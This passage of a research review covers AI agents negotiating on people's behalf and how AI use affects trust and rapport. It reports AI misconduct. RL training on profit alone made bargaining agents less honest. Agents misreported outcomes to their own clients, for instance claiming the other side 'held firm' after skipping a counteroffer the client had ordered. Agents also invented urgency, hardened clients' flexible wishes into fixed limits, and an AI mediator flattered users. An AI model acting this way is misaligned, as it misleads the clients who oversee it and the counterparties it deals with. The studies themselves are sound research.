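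Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward whatever earns it more reward. The reward was the trained agent's share of the gains and did not favor lying. Trained buyers' honesty fell by about 0.35 points, and trained sellers' by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the training method. Under the harsher method, sellers' average price was above the buyers' limit, so buyers lost money by dealing with them. More negotiations also failed.

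The measured fall in honesty should worry anyone who plans to train bargaining agents on profit alone, although it comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The trained agents did most of their damage through their offers. In one sale of salt, a trained seller wrote that it wanted a fair price that benefited both parties while asking $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17. The buyer paid $6.50. The judge rated the seller 0 for honesty, even though its message was as bland as the untrained model's, so part of the measured fall may be the judge's reaction to greedy prices.

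### When the client stays in touch

The agents described so far got their instructions once and then worked alone. Real clients often check in, answer questions and approve the result. Pan and colleagues built a test called PRESENT to find out whether this changes what agents do. When a client was present, the agent had to ask for the client's private information instead of finding it in its instructions. Another language model played the client, who sent opening guidance, answered questions during the talks and had to approve the final deal, but could not see the messages between the two agents.

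The study used seven games: a simple sale, a $100 split, two games about dividing items, a service contract, a used car and a bicycle with limits of $650 and $750. Eight models from four developers each played every game 100 times with a client on one side and 100 times with no client, for 11,200 runs in all. The same model always played both agents, so a stronger model on one side can't explain the results.

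Agents with a client earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 35.8% in the simple sale and 25.9% in the $100 split, where one side's extra dollar comes out of the other's. In the two games about dividing items, where both sides can gain by trading what each values less, having a client made no significant difference. The agents seem to have become better at claiming a larger share, but no better at finding trades that help both sides. The 13.7% also averages games that count payouts differently. A car seller's payout is the whole price and a bicycle seller's is only the amount above $650, so an extra $50 is a far larger percentage gain in the bicycle game.

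Pan and colleagues compared the strategies of agents with and without a client. Agents with a client made opening offers that were 0.30 standard deviations more ambitious on average, though less ambitious in one of the item games. They also made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. The average concession was the distance from the first offer to the last, divided by the number of offers after the first, so a seller who goes from $80 to $60 concedes $10 a time in two steps and $5 a time in four. Agents with a client made 5.0 offers on average and agents without one made 2.9, which explains much of the drop in concession size.

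The third measure was preference hardening, in which an agent presents its client's flexible wish to the other side as a fixed limit. This rose from 2.9% of negotiations to 17.4%. One client said that a figure was only a target and asked the agent not to make it any firmer, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Tom's delegate likewise turned "I would rather not go above $50" into "he cannot". Some of the rise may occur because a client who describes wishes in conversation gives the agent something to harden, while an agent working alone has mostly a formula for its payoff.

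The agents also misled people more. To find out which part of the client's involvement was responsible, Pan and colleagues tested two kinds of client. One was passive throughout and answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The other gave real guidance at the start and was passive afterwards.

| Client's part | Change in payout | Misbehavior toward the client | Misbehavior toward the other side |
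|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Impossible | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The payout depended on what the client said. The gain disappeared when the client was passive, and opening guidance restored about half of it. Misbehavior depended much less on the client's words. A client who contributed nothing useful still got a false or misleading report in 8.6% of negotiations. Longer talks give an agent more chances to misbehave, but they accounted for only about a third of the increase in misbehavior toward the other side. Pan and colleagues don't know what causes the rest.

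The most common offense against the other side was a false statement about the negotiation itself, such as exaggerating how far someone had moved. False urgency was rarer. In one run of the $100 split, an agent was demanding $75 and the other side had offered $10. The agent lowered its demand to $65 and warned that continued small steps would leave both parties with nothing, but it noted in its private reasoning that 30 turns remained and there was no urgency. The warning had no visible effect. The other side raised its offer by $5, just as it had the turn before, and the agent then lowered its demand by another $10 and repeated the warning.

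In another run of the same game, an agent misled its own client. The other side was asking for $43. The client told the agent to counter with $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side insisted. The agent agreed, then accepted $43 without making the counteroffer. It reasoned privately that another round risked delay or a broken deal. That judgment is defensible, but the client had made a different one. The agent then reported that the other side had "held firm at $43", and the client approved. The other side's client had told its agent to settle for $41 if it met firm resistance. An offer of $42 would probably have succeeded, so the misled client lost about a dollar and never learned that the agent had skipped the counteroffer.

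The 14.3% average has some limitations. An agent without a client has nobody to misreport to, so the rate of this misbehavior could only rise from zero when an agent had a client. The rate also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, misled its client in 50.0% of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. The seven models other than Haiku averaged about 9%. The AI judge's labels matched one researcher's well, but that researcher labeled only 20 negotiations.

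Pan and colleagues ran further tests on four of the models that bear on Anthropic's question about how often an agent should check with its client. When they removed the final approval step, misbehavior toward the client fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, while payouts barely changed. Agents describe the deal when they ask for approval, so each request gives them a chance to misdescribe it. Removing the step would still be a bad remedy, because the client would lose the power to refuse. Letting the client read the messages between the agents didn't help, as the rate barely changed, at 13.9%.

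### Whether misleading pays

Pan and colleagues found that the correlation between an agent's misbehavior and its own payout was never higher than 0.03, and they conclude that the misbehaviors are failures rather than tactics. That is convincing for false reports to clients, which would hardly raise a price. The result is weaker evidence about lying in general, because their count leaves out the bluffs an agent would use to get more money. Preference hardening, the nearest thing to a bluff that they measured, had a correlation of only 0.08 with payout.

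Zhu and colleagues counted bluffs and found a small gain. They analyzed 3,270 completed deals over several issues and compared each side's share of the gains with how much more it had lied than its opponent. One extra lie per message went with a share 3.2 percentage points larger. A typical difference in lying went with 1.9 points, or about 56 cents in Maya and Tom's $30 range. The lies themselves may have added less than that, because aggressive bargainers may both lie more and demand more. The analysis also left out negotiations that ended without a deal, so it would miss any deals that lying prevented.

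Zhu and colleagues found that the side with the better reputation got the smaller share. A one-unit advantage in reputation went with a loss of almost 23 points, but one unit is the whole length of the scale, and the two sides' scores were usually close together. With a typical difference in reputation, the better-reputed side lost 1.8 points, about as much as lying gained.

This doesn't mean that a good reputation is a handicap in business. Another AI judge scored reputation after reading a single negotiation, rating qualities such as integrity, reciprocity and collaboration, and there were no later deals in which a good reputation could help. A negotiator who trades fairly scores well on these qualities but also gives more away. The judge also couldn't see the private facts that would expose a lie, so an agent could deceive the other side and still score well. GPT-5.2 had the best reputation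 of the 13 models and the second-highest rate of lying.

The grocery sales give another reason to doubt that deception brings much. Standard theory predicts that an agent who knows the other side's limit will capture most of the gains, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that it got less than half. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 70% of the gains and the sellers 29%, although the sellers had been misleading. The informed agents gave way to the ambitious prices the uninformed ones proposed. Comparing the average earnings of more and less honest models can't show whether deception helps, because each model played against itself and the two sides' shares averaged about half whatever they wrote.

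An ambitious opening offer predicted success much better than any of this misconduct did. Its correlation with payout in the tests by Pan and colleagues was 0.39. Maya's delegate can open at $80 without writing anything false. On this evidence, clients would lose very little money if a provider stopped its agents from lying about the goods, and Maya would not have to refund Tom when he finds the weld. All three studies scored each deal separately, so no agent lost a customer by lying.

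## Trust in a person who uses an AI

An agent that lies may lose its client future customers. But even if nobody has lied to him, Tom might trust Maya less just because he knows she uses an AI. Several recent experiments measure how people treat someone they believe is using one. Others measure how AI-written text affects readers who don't know where it came from, and they mostly find the opposite effect.

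### Whom or what Tom trusts

Trusting someone means accepting a risk that they could exploit, as in the trust game. If Tom pays Maya $60 before he has seen the bicycle, he trusts her. If he brings a mechanic and pays after the inspection, he may think just as well of her, but he relies on her much less. Many studies measure only how well people think of someone, by asking how trustworthy that person seems.

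When Maya uses an AI, Tom can trust her, her AI, or a particular message. He trusts Maya if he relies on her not to hide a defect. He trusts her AI if he relies on it not to invent facts or garble her instructions. He trusts a message if he acts on what it claims, for example that the tires are new. He could believe that claim and still suspect Maya of hiding something else. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which arguments presented as AI-written were as persuasive as those presented as human-written, although people rated the AI as a less trustworthy source.

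Maya is trustworthy if she would not exploit the risk Tom takes. An AI can change how much Tom trusts her without changing how trustworthy she is. If it makes a dishonest seller sound candid, buyers get cheated, and if it makes an honest seller look dishonest, she and the buyer may miss a good deal.

### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played five short games for money. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one player's decision, but that player still received the winnings. In some pairs a random draw gave the decision to ChatGPT, and in others the player chose whether to delegate it. The partner made two decisions, one that applied if the player decided and one that applied if ChatGPT did. Nobody saw how anyone else had played,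 so people could react only to knowing that an AI was involved.

| Game | Measure | A person decides for the partner's side | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sender | Share who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, receiver | Average amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
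| Coordination game | Share who gave the most common answer | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In the stag hunt, both players earn 8 if both cooperate, but someone who cooperates alone earns 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if you expect the other player to cooperate too. In the coordination game, players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five.

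The two trust game rows measure trust and trustworthiness separately, and both fell. Senders could risk 2 units, which the experimenters tripled, and they gained if the receiver returned more than 2. Receivers returned a little less to a sender whose ChatGPT had trusted them, and the human sender bore that loss.

The senders' caution was partly justified, because ChatGPT sent money readily but returned little. In the stag hunt, however, it always cooperated, so anyone who played safe against it earned 5 units instead of 8. They couldn't discover their mistake because they received no feedback.

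People also reacted to the partner's choice to delegate. On an index that combines all the decisions by their effect on payoffs, they scored 0.69 when playing a person and 0.65 when playing ChatGPT if a random draw had assigned ChatGPT. When the partner could choose, the scores were 0.71 and 0.63. About half of the extra gap comes from better treatment of partners who chose to play themselves. If the same holds in bargaining, Maya would gain some goodwill by answering Tom in person when he knows she could have sent a delegate.

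The penalty disappeared when players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. Their index was 0.71, no lower than that of people who knew they faced a person, even though they expected many partners to delegate to ChatGPT. They were right, since players delegated 41% of decisions when they could do so secretly and nearly as many, 38%, when the partner would know.

Dvorak and colleagues also let some players adjust ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. This made no difference to how partners treated them. The AI's decisions all came from an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each game lasted one round, so the experiment can't show whether people would have come to trust a reliable AI over time.

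### The cost of an AI label in group bargaining

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points, and told them that some of the others might be AI agents. In fact, every player was human, and the experimenters had assigned the labels "Human" and "AI" at random. Players saw their opponents' labels but not their own.

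Any two of the three players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, if they kept to it for ten seconds. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily for two minutes, so haggling cost everyone money. The same group played ten rounds with the same labels.

In groups that contained both labels, players labeled AI earned £0.73 per round on average and players labeled Human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. The gap began with the opening offers. When players labeled Human faced one opponent with each label, they offered 3.33 points to the one labeled Human and 2.39 to the one labeled AI. Players labeled AI, who did not know their own label, made nearly the same distinction.

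Players labeled AI earned less than those labeled Human mainly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined, which accounts for 71% of the difference in earnings. The other 29% came from being left out more often. Players labeled AI were in 83.5% of the final deals, compared with 88.2% for those labeled Human. Even when all three players had agreed to the division, players labeled AI earned about 12 pence less per round.

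Godazgar and colleagues told half of the groups that the AI players were autonomous agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. They expected the second description to reduce the penalty, but the penalty was £0.16 with autonomous agents and £0.15 with delegates. The study was very slightly too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a client who sends an AI delegate should expect other people to treat it much as they would treat an autonomous one.

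A small opening offer isn't quite a measure of trust, because it doesn't show that the proposer fears being cheated. Proposers may have thought that an AI would accept less, or that an AI's winnings mattered less, and the experiment can't distinguish these motives. The ten-second wait comes closer to a test of trust, because a partner could walk away during it. Initial deals broke up 18.0% of the time when both players were labeled AI and 13.4% of the time when both were labeled Human, although these pairs also came from differently composed groups.

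Players could communicate only by moving around a grid of possible divisions, whereas Maya can explain herself to Tom. Her explanations might reduce the gap, or the label might make Tom distrust them too. Also, 9% of participants later said they had doubted that the AI players were AI.

### Paying to punish people who used AI

A low offer to an AI benefits the person who makes it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) instead tested whether people would give up their own money to hurt someone for using a language model. The potential targets had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in five pictures. Some had been able to consult a language model, which always gave correct answers.

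A second group of 491 people, representative of the UK, each had 40 pence and could destroy 5 pence of a counter's bonus for every penny they gave up, with no gain to themselves. On average they destroyed about 10% of the bonus if the counter had no access to the model, 14% if the counter had used it once, 25% for three uses and 36% for five. Participants disagreed a lot, though, and half of them destroyed 20% or less of even the heaviest users' bonuses.

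People probably punished the counters more for getting unearned money than for being untrustworthy. The bonus rewarded work that the counters had avoided, and people who punished more also tended to rate the counters as lazier. Nobody pays Maya for writing her own messages, so Tom has less reason to feel that her AI got her something she didn't deserve. But he can punish her in a similar way, by refusing a price that would leave both of them better off.

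The experiment did contain one clear sign of distrust. Some counters reported their own use of the model, and the second group knew that these reports might be false. This second group destroyed 11.5% of the bonus of someone who claimed not to have used the model, compared with 9.7% when the experimenters had observed that the person didn't. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and it means that an honest person like Maya, who writes to Tom herself and truthfully says so, might end up slightly worse off than if he could have watched her type. People who admitted to using the model on every picture lost 32%, while those whose use was visible lost 36%.

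### What AI writing does when nobody mentions it

These penalties all depend on people knowing or believing that an AI is involved. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people are unaware of the AI. British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, such as immigration or climate policy. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from each person's notes or draft, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

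Readers who were told nothing about AI found the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs more confident, friendlier and better informed, and guessed that they were richer and better educated. These impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely than impressions formed from the writers' own words.

In a later experiment, 802 readers played the sender in the trust game, with 20 pence to keep or pass on to the supposed author of each of four paragraphs. On average, they passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The increase was 0.58 pence for paragraphs where the AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.49 pence where it had changed this most.

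The overall figure is somewhat artificial, because Röttger and colleagues chose equal numbers of paragraphs from the two extremes. The AI also changed impressions most when the writer's own text was weak, so many of the largest gains may come from comparison with a poor paragraph. The experimenters set the returns, not the writers, so the study shows that AI text made readers accept more risk, but not whether they should have. There is no obvious reason why a person who pastes in a clear, confident paragraph would be more likely to return money.

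In a sale, Tom may use Maya's clumsy or careful wording to guess how she treats her belongings. If an AI drafts her messages, he loses this evidence and probably sees wording that raises his trust instead. Political paragraphs aren't offers, though, and someone bargaining with more money at stake may read more suspiciously than a participant with 20 pence.

### What a label does to an apology

Khadpe and colleagues studied AI labels on messages while keeping the wording the same. Participants imagined that they had organized a neighborhood event with a friend, John, who then sent a message thanking them, apologizing, bragging or blaming them. ChatGPT wrote all of the messages, but only half carried a label saying that parts were written with the help of AI.

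The first study, with 119 people, measured how much a message reveals about its sender. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like this, then how likely a cold person would be. The score is the warm rating divided by the sum of both ratings. If a participant gives 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 0.8, and the message is good evidence that John is warm. A score of 0.5 means the message is not evidence either way.

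Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame scored 0.39. With a label, both scored 0.50. Participants treated the labeled apology as no evidence of warmth. They also seemed to treat the labeled blame as no evidence of coldness, although the change for blame was not statistically significant.

In the second study, 280 people rated John himself on qualities including kindness and trustworthiness. The label lowered his rating from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7 for the apology and from 5.59 to 4.76 for the thanks. His ratings for the brag and the blame rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label weakens whatever a message would otherwise have shown about its sender. The evidence supports this well for kind messages. For unkind ones, it shows only that the label didn't noticeably lower John's rating, but that is enough to show that people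 don't always think less of someone's character for using AI.

Participants did think less of John's abilities when he used AI, whatever he wrote. When asked why he had used it, they mostly guessed that he needed help finding the words, and only rarely that he didn't care. That is fairly charitable, but an apology still did John less good when he used AI to write it.

In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they thought AI had written the hosts' profiles. This happened when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, a pattern called the Replicant Effect. In such a mixture, an honest host can lose trust just because readers suspect that AI wrote their profile. The same can happen to an honest seller on a website full of polished listings.

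*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested disclosure in thirteen experiments, with cases ranging from professors to investment funds. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the more than 5,000 participants consistently trusted people less for disclosing that they used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, adds that disclosure also lowered trust among participants who already suspected AI use, so it does more than confirm a suspicion.

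### Whether the text or the label matters

These results conflict only if we ignore what varied in each experiment.

| Study | What actually differed | What people knew | Effect on the person using, or labeled as, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | The text | Nothing about AI | Readers risked 1.56p more, out of 20p |
| Dvorak and colleagues, secret delegation | Who decided | That ChatGPT might be deciding | No loss |
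| Dvorak and colleagues, open delegation | Who decided | That ChatGPT was deciding | 62% trusted, down from 74% |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Only the label | That AI had helped | Less credit for thanks and apologies |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Only the label | That a player was "AI" | 18% lower earnings |
| Niszczota and Grützner | How the work was done | How often the person used AI | Up to 36% of the bonus destroyed |

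AI-written text raises trust, but labeling it as AI-written lowers trust. People who receive an email in 2026 usually know only that the sender may have used AI. In the one experiment here that tested this possibility in games, it did not affect trust. The results for Airbnb profiles suggest that it matters more when a reader has a particular text to be suspicious of.

None of these studies combined AI text with a label in a negotiation, but studies in other fields offer hints. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research in which people preferred advertisements made by AI, though disclosure reduced that preference. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes computer-written news articles that readers rated as more credible than human-written ones when they didn't know a computer had written them. Readers who were told who had written each article preferred those attributed to a person.

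The effect of an AI label probably depends on what Tom has to trust. He can check "The tires are new" on Saturday, so he has little reason to care who phrased it. "I'd hate for you to have any trouble with it" is useful to him only as evidence about Maya, so a label should reduce his trust in her most there. If so, it should be safest for Maya to use a labeled AI for facts and write kind remarks herself.

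For now, Maya does best if she uses an AI and Tom never finds out. But the University of Arizona also reports that people who use AI lose more trust when someone else exposes it than when they disclose it themselves. Tom will meet Maya when he collects the bicycle, so she is more likely to be exposed than a stranger who ships it would be. Whether she should have to tell him depends on more than what is best for her.

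### A mediator that both sides have to trust

An AI mediator doesn't represent anyone, so people have to trust the AI itself. Maya has to believe it won't pass on what she says about the shop's offer, and Tom has to believe it isn't secretly on her side. The mediation can fail if either of them keeps quiet.

Good design can reduce how much trust it takes to confide in an AI mediator. Yang and Nyarko's mediator, for example, entered only after the price was settled. People were candid with it, but that doesn't show they would confide in an AI mediator while the price was still open.

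*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* compared AI coaching before a negotiation with coaching by professional mediators, and asked people directly about their trust in the mediator. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale among the 20 who talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and from 3.09 to 3.73 among the 18 who talked to a human mediator.

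The gains are almost identical, but with groups this small the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations. The AI didn't mention being an AI unless someone asked, so the ratings may not show how people regard a mediator they know is a machine. The roommates were also fictional and no negotiation followed, so the study couldn't test the hardest part, which is keeping the trust of two people who want different things.

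The study did reveal one way a mediator might win trust too easily, by agreeing with people or praising them. The AI did this in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI considered the disputed issues slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a person considered them less important. An AI that tells both Maya and Tom that their prices are reasonable might be popular with both and leave them further apart.

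The researchers then told the AI to praise less and question more, and tested it on 22 other students. Praise fell to 16.8% of messages. Trust rose only from 3.00 to 3.41, which could be due to chance. The smaller rise may mean that people trust a mediator less when it flatters them less, but a sample of 22 is too small to tell.

### Whether the penalty will fade

Many people expect these penalties to disappear as AI becomes ordinary. The University of Arizona calls this an open question. The expectation covers several claims, because people can become familiar with a particular partner, with AI in general, or with a world where everyone uses it.

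Godazgar and colleagues provide the best evidence on familiarity with a partner, because their groups played together for ten rounds. The gap in earnings narrowed by an average of 0.4 pence per round, which would take it from about 17 pence in the first round to 13 in the last, but the change was not statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a fall from 20 pence to 10, or with a small increase.

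The averages combine some opposite trends. In groups with two AI labels and one Human, the gap was much smaller in the last five rounds than over the game as a whole, but in groups with a Human majority it didn't shrink. Players labeled Human increasingly favored opponents labeled Human over those labeled AI. In their opening offers, this advantage grew from about 0.6 points in the first round to 1.1 in the last.

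This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people start with a mistaken view of AI and correct it through experience. All the players were human, so anyone who watched closely for ten rounds would have seen no machinelike behavior to dislike. Perhaps players labeled AI came to accept smaller shares after receiving smaller offers, and so taught their opponents that low offers worked. In that case, repeated play would preserve the penalty, whatever originally caused it.

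But the ten rounds took no more than 20 minutes, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of living with AI. The evidence on general familiarity is mixed. Nearly half of the players in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues had used ChatGPT before, and their reactions were not significantly milder. Positive attitudes toward AI, however, were associated with a smaller penalty. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular users of language models increased their punishments less steeply as a counter relied more on the model. But people who like AI are more likely to use it regularly, so this doesn't show that regular use makes people more forgiving.

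The Replicant Effect suggests that the penalty for using AI might vanish if everyone used it, because nobody would stand out. The opening offers in Godazgar and colleagues' study support this only in part. When people faced one player labeled AI and one labeled Human, they offered the one labeled AI about 0.8 points less. When both opponents had the same label, offers to two AIs were still 0.5 points lower than offers to two Humans. Standing out seems to explain less than half of the 0.8-point gap.

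The most promising way to reduce the trust penalty is for an AI to behave better than people expect. Godazgar and colleagues cite experiments in which the penalty was smaller or undetectable when AI agents acted fairly or when groups shared cooperative norms, and one in which people learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners to human ones. Maya's AI delegate might likewise regain some of the trust she loses when it is labeled as an AI by answering Tom's question about the frame truthfully. But Tom would have to deal with it more than once, or hear from other buyers, to know that it was honest.

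## Rapport when an AI writes the words or shapes the face

Tom will rarely buy from the same seller often enough to learn whether her AI is honest. In a first exchange he has to go by how the conversation feels, and an AI can now create much of that feeling. It can thank him for his patience, ask after his daughter and soften a refusal. Whether this can replace real rapport between negotiators depends on how rapport helps them.

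### What rapport is

Two people have rapport when they pay attention to each other, are friendly, and coordinate their behavior, so that one smiles when the other jokes. Drolet and Morris (2000), in *Rapport in Conflict Resolution*, stress that rapport is a feature of the pair rather than of either person. Freud and others had used the word for one person's view of another, which proved hard to study. Later research on doctors and therapists treated rapport as something an onlooker can see. When people watch a conversation without sound and rate its rapport, their ratings correlate with the speakers' own.

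Liking can be one-sided. Tom may like Maya because of her listing, before she knows he exists. Trust doesn't require warmth, and Tom may pay a gruff mechanic in advance because of his good reputation. Even after a delightful chat with Maya, Tom may refuse to pay before he has seen the frame.

Rapport could help negotiators by making them ask more questions and reveal what matters most to them, so that they find trades like the one over the child seat. It could also keep them talking, because someone who feels a connection is less likely to take a blunt counteroffer as an insult. The evidence that it keeps them talking is stronger.

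### Seeing each other

In Drolet and Morris's first experiment, 134 business students acted out a wage strike in pairs. The union opened at $11 an hour and management at $10. The strike could last up to 22 simulated days, and it cost both sides money after the second day. The students could not speak, so each day both sides wrote an offer on a slip of paper. Some pairs sat facing each other, while others sat side by side and were told not to look at each other.

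The two groups settled on almost the same wage, $10.53 face to face and $10.56 side by side. But the strike lasted 8.21 days on average for pairs who could see each other and 12.90 days for those who couldn't. Both groups had set equally ambitious goals before the talks, so expecting to see each other had not made the face-to-face students aim lower. Something during the silent exchange of offers helped the face-to-face pairs concede sooner. All the students had read that the two sides had a good working relationship. Hostile negotiators might have done better side by side, as in the older barrier experiments.

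This experiment didn't measure rapport, so Drolet and Morris ran another with 42 students who had never met. Each pair introduced themselves and talked for five minutes about good experiences at Stanford, either in the same room or by speakerphone from adjacent rooms. They then went to separate rooms and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned $6 if both cooperated and $3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned $1 and the other earned $9.

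The students who met rated their rapport at 5.45 out of 7, and those who spoke by phone rated it at 4.52. Two judges who watched silent recordings, without knowing that some pairs had been on the phone, also saw more rapport between the people who had met (4.35 against 3.67). The pairs who had met were more likely to cooperate, and the difference was statistically explained by their rapport, not by their individual good moods or their expectations of the partner.

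That explanation is tentative because the study had only 21 pairs. Drolet and Morris assigned the medium at random but could not assign rapport, so another effect of meeting in person might have produced both the rapport and the cooperation. The judges also gave surprisingly high scores to the telephone pairs, who couldn't see each other. Some of the apparent matching of posture and gesture probably comes from the rhythm of pleasant conversation, which people can pick up by voice alone.

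### Ten minutes on the phone

The first experiment in *Schmooze or Lose* compared negotiating in person with negotiating by email, which carries neither gesture nor voice. The negotiators who used email skipped the small talk and asked fewer clarifying questions, so misunderstandings remained. They tried to compensate with explicit remarks about the relationship, but these did less to prevent mistrust than ordinary conversation did.

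Stanford Business School's *Email and the Schmooze Factor*, an account of the same research program, gives an example of how such talks broke down. One negotiator suggested $1.2 million and said he wanted a fair settlement. The other called the figure ridiculous and lectured him about sunk costs. Successful email negotiators included lines such as "Thanks for your flexibility in working with me on these points." Such a line would sound stilted in person, but in an email it takes the place of a nod. Talks also broke down less often between negotiators from the same business school than between those from different schools, presumably because schoolmates gave each other the benefit of the doubt.

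In the second experiment, half of the pairs had a short phone call, in which they could not discuss business, before negotiating by email. According to the published version of *Schmooze or Lose*, the callers felt more rapport and planned to be more trusting, though no less ambitious. They got better deals and felt better about them. According to the 2000 working paper, this was mainly true of pairs of a man and a woman, so a call may not help everybody.

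Nadler, one of the four researchers, then ran a larger test, reported in *Legal Negotiation and Communication Technology* (2003). She paired 146 law students from two universities to negotiate the purchase of a company car by email over a week, and told half of the pairs to start with a call of five to ten minutes to get to know each other. A pair could earn up to 30,000 points together if each side gave way on the issues it cared about less to gain on those it cared about more. If they walked away, they got 24,000 between them.

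| | Call first | Email only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached no deal | 3 of 35 | 14 of 37 |
| Average joint score, failures included | 27,943 | 26,703 |
| How cooperative they felt beforehand (1 to 7) | 4.77 | 3.88 |
| Messages that revealed the sender's priorities | 17.9% | 10.2% |
| Messages that mentioned the sender's other options | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Trust in future dealings with the partner (1 to 7) | 5.17 | 4.36 |

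The students who had talked shared more information, as the usual account of rapport predicts, and their partners were more likely to share information in return. But the extra information doesn't seem to have made the deals more valuable. Each pair that failed to reach a deal scored 24,000, so the averages imply that those that succeeded scored about 28,300 whether they had talked or not. The call raised the average because fewer pairs failed.

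Lack of information doesn't explain most of the failures either. In nine of the 14 email-only pairs that reached no deal, the last offer would have left both students better off than walking away, but one student refused it. None of the three failed pairs that had a call first turned down an offer like that. The call may have helped the most difficult pairs reach mediocre deals, which hid an improvement among the rest. Still, the simplest explanation is that ten minutes of chat made people less willing to reject a good offer out of irritation.

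This matches the strike experiment and the comparison of video with chat, where video pairs got no better deals but ended without a deal far less often. Rapport seems to affect whether and how soon people agree much more than what they agree on.

### When software suggests the friendly words

If rapport mostly prevents irritation, an AI drafter might do the same, since it can remove "that figure is ridiculous" before Maya sends it. Some evidence comes from smart replies, the short answers that messaging apps suggest and users can send with one tap. *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (Dolan, 2023) describes two experiments that Hohenstein, Jung and colleagues ran with smart replies.

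In the first, 361 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chatted in pairs for about seven minutes. Each pair had to agree on three changes to improve how the site handles unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly gave smart replies to both people, one or neither. With smart replies available, people sent 10.2% more messages per minute, and 14.3% of messages came from the suggestions.

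When people used the AI's suggestions, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. When partners suspected someone of using the suggestions, they rated that person as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering, even if the suspicion was wrong. Partners guessed only slightly better than chance, so many people who typed every word themselves were rated lower.

The evidence that suspicion lowers ratings is weaker than the evidence on the effects of smart replies, because the researchers controlled who had smart replies but not who was suspected of using them. A partner who wrote short, flat messages may have seemed both unfriendly and automated, in which case the suspicion didn't cause the low rating. The experiments that assigned AI labels at random give better evidence that believing an AI is involved does harm.

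In the second experiment, 291 pairs got Google's usual suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative because people sent them, not because they saw them. Jung concluded that whoever controls the suggestions has some control over the relationship. The provider of Maya's drafter therefore partly decides how friendly her sale will be. But these pairs were solving a shared problem, and nobody lost money when the other person got their way, so the experiments don't show whether warmth from suggested replies would last through an argument about price.

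### Closeness to an invented student

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested how close people feel to a partner whose words an AI wrote. In the study, 492 students in Germany took turns with a partner in answering a series of questions, a procedure that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The exchange looked live, but six students had written some of the partner's answers beforehand in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the others in February 2024, in the voices of six students it had made up. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant feeling closer.

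In the first study, all participants believed their partner was human. After personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, participants felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). After small talk, they felt slightly closer to the real students, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words.

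The comparison put the humans at a disadvantage. People normally build rapport by responding to what the other person has just said, but these students couldn't because they had written their answers before the online exchanges began. The study shows that an AI writes more engaging monologues about personal matters than a student in a laboratory does, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests.

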